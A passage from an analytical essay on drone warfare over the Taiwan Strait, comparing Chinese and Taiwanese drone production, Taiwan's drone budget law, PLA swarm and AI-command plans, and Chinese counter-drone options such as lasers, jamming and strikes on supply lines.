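DJI's market share does not measure China's strength in the Strait, because camera quadcopters can't do most of what drones would have to do there. They typically fly for about half an hour with a very light load. Pettyjohn and Campbell want the outer zone of their plan to have aerial drones that can carry a heavy warhead at least 300 kilometres, and explosive boats with a range of about 750 kilometres. These need bigger engines, sensors that can find a ship at sea, and navigation that works under jamming, none of which a company has to make to sell camera drones.

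Some of the commercial advantage carries over to weapons. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Russia was building a long-range attack drone, the Garpiya, with Chinese engines and electronics, so Chinese suppliers can already support production of the heavier type. Engineers who have spent years making flight controllers cheap and reliable can do the same for a weapon. Factories can convert some of their production lines, and huge civilian orders keep down the price of motors and batteries.

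Close to shore, where short range matters less, soldiers can use commercial quadcopters almost unchanged, as both sides have done in Ukraine. But this helps a defender on the beach more than an attacker, who must first carry the drones across the Strait.

There is little solid evidence of what the PLA has ordered. Trade press reports from late 2024 onward said that Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, had an order for nearly a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. Without a published contract or a named model, outsiders can't tell whether the drones have arrived or whether they could cross the Strait. The general build-up is better documented. Buckley and Chang Chien report that the PLA is expanding its fleets of uncrewed aircraft and boats and investing heavily in ways to detect and jam those of other militaries.

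### Taiwan's small base

Pettyjohn and Campbell put Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, citing DSET, a government-funded Taiwanese research institute. The official target is 180,000 a year by 2028, about twenty times as many. Output has probably grown since the estimate. Buckley and Chang Chien report that Taiwan exported $115 million of drones in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. They went to the Czech Republic and other countries, and many ended up in Ukraine. The government wants Taiwan to make 100,000 drones a month by 2030 and export about half.

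Taiwan's record gives some reason to doubt that it will meet its drone targets. In 2022 it set out to buy 3,200 military drones from local companies by mid-2024, but Kessler reports that the defence ministry bought only about 1,000 in the first half of 2024 and missed the goal. The government then raised its target to 48,750 military drones by 2027 and, in January 2026, to 200,000. The armed forces had about 1,600 when they published the defence report described in Naval News' *Taiwan Defense Report Highlights Area Denial Progress*.

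Few of Taiwan's own drones could reach the outer zone. The best known is the Chien Hsiang, which soldiers launch from a truck. Kessler describes plans for 104 by 2025, and later for up to 200 of a second version with a reported range of 1,000 kilometres. The Mighty Hornet I, a small attack drone, is easier to carry, but its operator can control it only within 8 to 10 kilometres.

### The 208,200 drones and the law to pay for them

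The present plan is far larger. It includes up to 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats, according to Taiwan's defence ministry figures cited in OODA Loop's *Taiwan Budget Calls for $6.6B for Attack Drones, Unmanned Surface Vessels*. yam News gives the same figures and describes the boats as small suicide craft. These figures are upper limits, not orders. The need for boats may already be larger. Taiwan News reports that demand is likely to exceed 1,500, although that total includes boats for patrol and research.

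The Cabinet asked for NT$210 billion ($6.6 billion) to buy all this by the end of 2031. That averages about $31,000 per vehicle, roughly ten times what the Pentagon now expects to pay for a small quadcopter. The boats raise the average, and the budget may include launchers and training. Even so, either many of the drones are bigger than quadcopters or Taiwan expects to pay a lot for non-Chinese parts.

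Parliament had already refused once to fund Taiwanese drones. President Lai wanted NT$1.25 trillion in extra defence spending, but in May 2026 the opposition majority cut it to NT$780 billion and restricted it to foreign arms, as recorded in the Legislative Yuan's *115年度中央政府保衛國家安全及強化不對稱戰力計畫採購特別預算案審查報告（修正本）* (2026). In August parliament voted 60 to 50 for the opposition's own drone law instead of the Cabinet's plan. According to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap (update)* (2026), the law sets spending at NT$240 billion "in principle" and lets parliament approve more. The law was promulgated on 11 September, according to yam News.

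The law only sets an expected NT$40 billion a year for six years, and the government has to find each year's money and get parliament to approve it, though press accounts often treat the full NT$240 billion as already secured. The law covers all three systems the defence ministry wants, as well as other uncrewed vehicles, including imports. Kessler adds that the law puts the economics ministry in charge of the programme while the defence ministry does the buying, and creates a review committee chosen by parliament.

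The Kuomintang argues that yearly votes let the military buy in stages and keep up with the technology. Its leaders also worry about waste and about contracts going to the ruling party's friends. In Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026), Cathy Fang of DSET agrees that Taiwan should buy in batches but argues that this doesn't require a new budget fight each year. Drone designs in Ukraine can change every three to six weeks, so Taiwan could miss eight to 17 rounds of improvement in a year's delay. Fang's argument is more convincing, since a multi-year contract can allow for design changes, whereas a late budget stops purchases altogether.

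In September the Cabinet requested NT$55.9 billion in a separate supplementary budget for the first year of the three systems, well above the yearly NT$40 billion. The plan for 2027 was more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). That many attack drones would be at least four times DSET's estimate of Taiwan's annual output. At 40,000 a year, the military would need a little over five years to receive all 208,200.

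### Four million drones, and Ukraine's output

Chen Ping-hui, an engineering professor at National Taiwan University who co-chairs the economics ministry's panel of drone experts, thinks a high-intensity war could require 4 million drones and 10,000 sea drones. That is about 19 times the planned number of attack drones and nearly eight times the planned number of sea drones. yam News, citing The Economist, doesn't explain how Chen reached these figures or how long the war would last, so they are an informed guess. Even if Taiwan reached its 2030 goal and exported nothing, its factories would need 40 months to build 4 million drones. Chen expects a crisis to speed up production, as it did in Ukraine, but says Taiwan is short of people and money.

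Ukraine's own output is uncertain. Pettyjohn and Campbell put it at both 200,000 drones a month and "roughly 4.5 million in 2025", but the annual figure would require an average of 375,000 a month. Their endnote draws on articles from February, July and November 2025, so growth during the year may explain some of the gap. The annual figure may also be a plan rather than a count, since Ukraine's defence ministry said in March that it intended to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year.

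Even at the lower figure of 200,000 a month, Ukraine makes as many drones in a day and a half as DSET thought Taiwan made in a year. But Ukraine uses most of them at short range along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, month after month. Taiwan would be defending a small number of beaches, and its most important fighting might last weeks. It could therefore need far fewer drones than Ukraine, though still many more than it has.

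### Could the smaller producer win?

China would very probably win a race to build the most drones. It has the factories and the parts, and in a war it could keep producing while it bombed Taiwan's plants and blockaded the island's ports. Ukraine can still buy Chinese components through traders, but Taiwan would be at war with China. Kessler doubts that even tens of thousands of drones a year would be enough to counter China's capacity.

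However, the two sides don't need equal numbers of drones, because Taiwan's have to hit ships and landing craft, and China has a limited supply of both. Using the odds in the CNAS calculation, Taiwan would need about 5,600 long-range drones to disable 140 ships, the number of major surface combatants in China's fleet. If half as many drones got through, it would need 11,200. The formula is crude, but it puts the requirement in the thousands, and each of these drones would cost much more than a quadcopter. The requirement would rise if China built more interceptors, but not if DJI doubled its sales.

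Supporters of this view point to Iran, which kept attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz through more than a month of massive American and Israeli strikes, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because Iran has more than forty times as much land in which to hide launchers, and scaring off merchant ships is easier than stopping a navy that accepts losses. Many of Taiwan's anti-ship missiles are also on warships or at fixed sites, and Yuster Yu, a retired Taiwanese naval officer, told the newspaper that "the Chinese know where they are".

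In a blockade, Taiwan's stock of drones on the first day would be especially important. Pettyjohn told Buckley and Chang Chien that Taiwan should build up stockpiles as well as factories, emphasizing cheap, short-range attack drones. But if designs go out of date in weeks, a drone bought in 2027 may be easy to jam by 2030. Taiwan would have to keep replacing radios and software in drones it already owned, which the headline purchase figures don't show.

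Kessler also doubts that Taiwan could manage alone, and notes that many analysts, including some at RAND, think it could not hold off an invasion or a blockade without American help. Taiwan's drone crews might not have the American satellite images that Ukraine has used to find targets. Kessler thinks Taiwan could build a largely independent drone industry over a decade, but not in time for a war in the next few years.

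## The PLA's swarm plans and its answers to the hellscape

China's factories could supply drones for an attack on Taiwan as well as for export. PLA officers and engineers have written a great deal about how they would use them, but less about how a fleet would survive enemy drones.

### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. The first, mechanization, meant acquiring modern ships, aircraft and vehicles in large numbers. The second, informatization, meant linking them through sensors and data networks, so that a radar in one place could guide a missile from another. In the third, intelligentized warfare, AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons throughout the force. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review for RAND, explain how each stage leads to the next. Modern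 weapons produce vast amounts of data, and the PLA wants AI to manage it and speed up decisions.

Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to move faster towards this third stage. But the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight such a war and keeps its definitions deliberately vague, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown University study (Bresnick, 2024). Outsiders have to piece the concept together from articles by individual officers and researchers.

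The biggest change would be in command. In 2025 two members of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, described a system rather like a ride-hailing app. Commanders would post targets as they appeared, and software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do, and assign one to the target.

The PLA has good reason to want this. Its units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat, according to *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026). *Peace Disease* also suggests that the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and hitting targets that weren't in the original plan. The PLA itself complains that many officers struggle to judge a situation independently or cope with surprises. Software could help, but these officers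 would also struggle to notice its mistakes.

PLA theorists want to use this speed to paralyse the enemy's whole force. They treat it as a network of sensors, communication links, command posts, weapons and supply lines, and aim to break the parts on which the others depend. In Taiwan that would mean blinding radars and cutting launch crews off from their headquarters. The four-zone plan from CNAS is fairly resistant to this because its crews need only the fleet's approximate location, though they still need a source for that information.

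### What the swarms would do

Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote in 2024 that cheap uncrewed vehicles on land, in the air and under water would divide tasks among themselves, slip through defences and carry out saturation attacks. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a leading PLA university, expect uncrewed systems to eventually match crewed ones in number and then become the "main actors" in war.

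Over Taiwan, the PLA's drones would first do reconnaissance, especially to find mobile launchers. Small Chinese drones can already pass a target's position to an armed drone or a one-way attack drone such as the CH-901, according to T2COM (2025), the US Army's Transformation and Training Command. The larger FH-95 can also jam the links between an enemy's sensors and its weapons.

Other drones would act as decoys, saturating Taiwan's air defenses and using up its interceptors. China has converted some of its retired J-6 fighters into drones, which look much more like crewed aircraft on radar than a quadcopter does. Taiwan would have to decide whether to shoot them down with expensive missiles that a blockade would make very hard to replace. Strike drones could then attack radars, launchers and command posts, while others checked the damage.

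In July 2026, a PLA helicopter and a drone stayed on Taiwan's side of the Strait's unofficial median line for nearly nine and a half hours. Chung (2026), in *What a helicopter’s flight in the Taiwan Strait*, reports that the PLA may have been practising a combination of drones, helicopters and rocket artillery. The drone and helicopter could find targets for the rockets, which would be a simpler use of drones than a swarm.

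### Systems on display and systems in use

Small drones like the CH-901 can't fly across the Strait, so something has to carry them. AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, displayed one possible carrier, a drone called the Jiu Tian, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. The 16-ton aircraft has a six-ton payload and a range of up to 8,000 kilometres, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow*. AVIC has promoted it as a mothership for smaller drones. It first flew in December 2025, but that doesn't show that it can release a swarm in combat or that the PLA has adopted it. It would be a large target for Taiwan's air defences, at least until China had destroyed most of them.

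Atlas launches its drones from the ground. It has a Swarm-2 launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, and state television broadcast its first full demonstration in March 2026, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The broadcast is evidence that the launcher works in conditions its makers chose, but it doesn't establish how many launchers the PLA owns or how well the drones would work under jamming.

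NUDT has publicly demonstrated the most advanced swarm software. In a January 2026 television programme cited by Wang and colleagues, one operator controlled more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up tasks such as watching several targets at once. This was a research test of a system that was not in service. The FH-95 is closer to ordinary military use, and T2COM dates its latest known swarm tests to November 2025.

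CETC, a state-owned electronics company that develops swarm technology, warned in September 2026 against being impressed by hundreds of drones flying together. Liang reports that it considers swarms of identical drones mature and able to reorganise after losses or jamming. It is less satisfied with mixed swarms of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and with the detection of small targets against a cluttered background. Because CETC has an interest in promoting swarms, the weaknesses it admits are more informative than the strengths it claims. A landing on Taiwan would need air, sea and ground forces to work together, and CETC thinks swarms are weakest at this.

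CETC also complained of overlapping projects and hype. Analysts warn of similar duplication in PLA infantry brigades, where units are trying out their own counter-drone measures, according to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026).

### What Chinese experts doubt

Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles for the RAND review, published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, along with officers' statements and news reports. Much of the research was about the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Researchers were trying to use AI at each step, combine data from different kinds of sensors, coordinate many drones and move data between them quickly.

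The evidence that the PLA was using any of this was very uneven. Units in several regions reported using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using it to speed up combat decisions and coordinate drones. NUDT's 200-drone test shows that the research has since reached real aircraft, but not that combat units can do the same.

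PLA authors are fairly open about the obstacles. Combat AI needs realistic data, and China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Recordings of complex air combat are scarce, and underwater data are scarcer still, so researchers propose making artificial data. They also worry about slow or broken communications and about officers who don't understand AI's limits. Some fear that officers will consider only the options the software offers. Others expect an enemy to feed the software false signals, maps and videos. Taiwan could exploit that weakness cheaply with dummy launchers and fake radio traffic.

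Many of these worries are old. Bresnick's Georgetown study drew on 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 about barriers to military AI. The articles already raised concerns about data, communications, cyber security, untrustworthy systems, poor sensors and weak testing, and many described the PLA as behind the US. Since then Chinese developers have flown large swarms, and in April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks. But the complaints about testing have persisted, and in September 2026 CETC was still asking for common standards and more realistic trials.

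Bresnick found experts worrying that unreliable AI might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or loss of control in the later literature. The two reviews may have covered different kinds of journal, or such doubts may have become harder to publish, as Bresnick had warned could happen under tighter political control.

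Some doubts remained. In January 2025 the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu (2025), both from China's National Defense University, ask whether commanders could let such a system decide when to fire. The system would deter an enemy much less without that power, but granting it would leave life and death to a machine. Rong and Hu also ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI "must remain subject to human control".

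Hu is a major general who designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, which gives the article more authority than a columnist's speculation. But Rong and Hu don't say who should approve an attack, or what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. The article's translator found no visible follow-up. The article is evidence that senior PLA thinkers have recognised the problem, but it doesn't commit the PLA to any rule.

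The same caution applies to most of this literature. It is good evidence of what Chinese researchers are working on, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA would do in a war. Many authors have no access to secret programmes, and those who do can't write freely about them. Some articles on swarm tactics are surveys of foreign tactics. Admissions of weakness deserve more weight than boasts because they can damage a career, though an engineer who wants funding has a reason to point out a gap. Purchases and repeated exercises by ordinary units would be better evidence than either.

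### Scorn in public, concern among specialists

China's defence ministry and military media have treated the hellscape with contempt. Easton recounts in the Naval War College study of Chinese reactions that a ministry spokesman said the plan's American advocates should "prepare to burn in hell". The PLA's main media outlet called the US a "paper tiger" and suggested that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived. Du Wenlong, a retired officer and television commentator, dismissed the plan as a "placebo" for Taiwan. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he also mocked the US for depending on China, which he said made 75 per cent of the world's drone components.

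Some of this mockery makes serious points. The US does depend on Chinese parts, and American forces would have to travel a long way. But the claim that Taiwan's forces would be dead by then assumes that the PLA could find them, and Jones and colleagues think it would be bad at finding hidden, moving targets.

Easton found that many Chinese military experts take the plan more seriously. They respect its central idea of using large numbers of cheap drones, which some see as one of the keys to future war. Some also read the hellscape as a strategy of cost imposition, intended to make China spend heavily on defences and keep reacting to American moves. That reading is plausible, since the drones are partly meant to make China fire expensive interceptors. But the strategy works only if the drones exist in quantity or Beijing believes they soon will. Easton concludes that the Communist Party authorities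 find the ideas disquieting but probably aren't convinced that the US has made them work.

The specialists have three main suggestions for defeating the plan: lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines.

### Lasers and the arithmetic of a salvo

China's existing defences are poorly suited to large numbers of small drones. Missiles are expensive and soon run out, while nets can stop only one drone at a time. *Rethinking Denial* (Rinaldi and Vartanian, 2025), an analysis for the US Army War College, reports that PLA anti-aircraft guns shot down only 40 per cent of their drone targets in a 2024 exercise.

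A laser can blind a drone's camera or burn through its body. Chinese analysts put the cost at about a dollar a shot, presumably excluding the laser itself, and say a laser can switch targets in under a second. In 2022 Chinese researchers tested three truck-mounted lasers and a radar against six small rotor drones at ranges of 1.8 to 3 kilometres, and judged the combination very effective. The test used only two drones per laser, far too few to saturate the defence.

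A one-way drone flying at 50 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres to a ship in 60 seconds. If the ship's laser needed five seconds for each drone, including the time to switch targets, it could destroy 12 in that time. The five seconds is an assumption, and bad weather or tougher drones would lengthen it. If 15 to 20 drones arrived together, about three to eight would still get through. But the laser could destroy 12 more in the next wave, as long as it had power and didn't overheat, whereas a missile launcher would eventually run out of missiles.

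Lasers would therefore work best against the drones sent to exhaust the fleet's interceptors, and less well against a large group arriving at once. A Harpoon missile would cross the same 3 kilometres in about 12 seconds, leaving a laser time for two attempts at most, and it is much harder to burn through. Taiwan could answer with bigger salvos, missiles mixed with the drones, and attacks from several directions. Reflective coatings, smoke and fog weaken a laser beam. Landing craft near the beach would probably have no lasers of their own.

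Rinaldi and Vartanian expected China to field lasers of 50 to 100 kilowatts in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. China may be moving faster at sea, since it paraded a naval laser, the LY-1, in September 2025. Power is also less of a problem on ships than on trucks because ships have generators.

High-power microwaves could be more dangerous to a salvo because one burst can damage the electronics of many drones. Two Chinese state companies displayed anti-drone weapons at Zhuhai that they said could destroy electronics up to 3 kilometres away. One claimed that its system could deal with 10,000 targets at a time, but that figure deserves little trust without a public test. Taiwan could shield its drones' electronics, though this would make the drones heavier and more expensive.

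### Jamming, and finding the crews

Electronic warfare would work best against drones that depend on GPS or a radio link to a pilot, including many of the quadcopters the Pentagon is buying and boats steered by satellite link. It would work less well against weapons that find ships with their own sensors. Near the beach, Taiwan could avoid radio jamming by controlling small drones through thin fibre-optic cables, a method common in Ukraine. The PLA would also have to avoid jamming itself, because its landing force and swarms would need radio links in the same small area.

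Better intelligence threatens the plan more, because it could help the PLA kill launch crews before they fired, and making the drones more autonomous wouldn't prevent that. But PLA authors aren't confident that the PLA can find small, hidden forces. In an internal PLA journal article about US Marines who would operate close to China, Yue, Wang and Li see weaknesses in detecting craft that are hard to see on radar. They also fear that uncrewed jammers could overwhelm PLA networks. Their remedies include combining military and civilian sensors and building more uncrewed craft.

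China could use its own swarms to counter the hellscape. Many cheap reconnaissance drones, connected to software that assigns weapons within seconds, would be the best way to hunt Taiwan's launch crews. The crews could respond by moving after each launch, setting out decoys and staying off the radio. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, suggests that institutional inertia in the PLA could also give Taiwan an advantage in learning from foreign wars, though it adds that the PLA's approach may prove better in the long run.

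### Supply lines, and the gap under water

Strikes on American logistics would hurt Paparo's version of the hellscape most, because they would hit both his drones and the forces those drones are meant to gain time for. Taiwan's version would suffer less at first. The US could reduce the danger by spreading stocks across many locations before a war.

Attacking American bases would also bring the US into a war that its president might otherwise stay out of. That prospect may restrain Chinese officers less than it seems, because the PLA already expects the US to intervene, according to *Taming the Hegemon*, a study from INSS at the US National Defense University. The study adds that China's civilian leaders might in future be more hopeful that the US would stay out. That hope would give them a strong reason to forbid the strikes, at least at the start.

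None of the three answers would do much against weapons already under water. Lasers and radio jamming hardly penetrate the sea, and Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", though they note it is working to improve. They want the US and its allies to build cheap underwater drones faster, for jobs such as laying mines and attacking ships. Taiwan's planned defence also includes underwater drones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (2026). But the big purchase its defence ministry has proposed consists of aerial drones and surface boats, which China's proposed defences are best able to stop.
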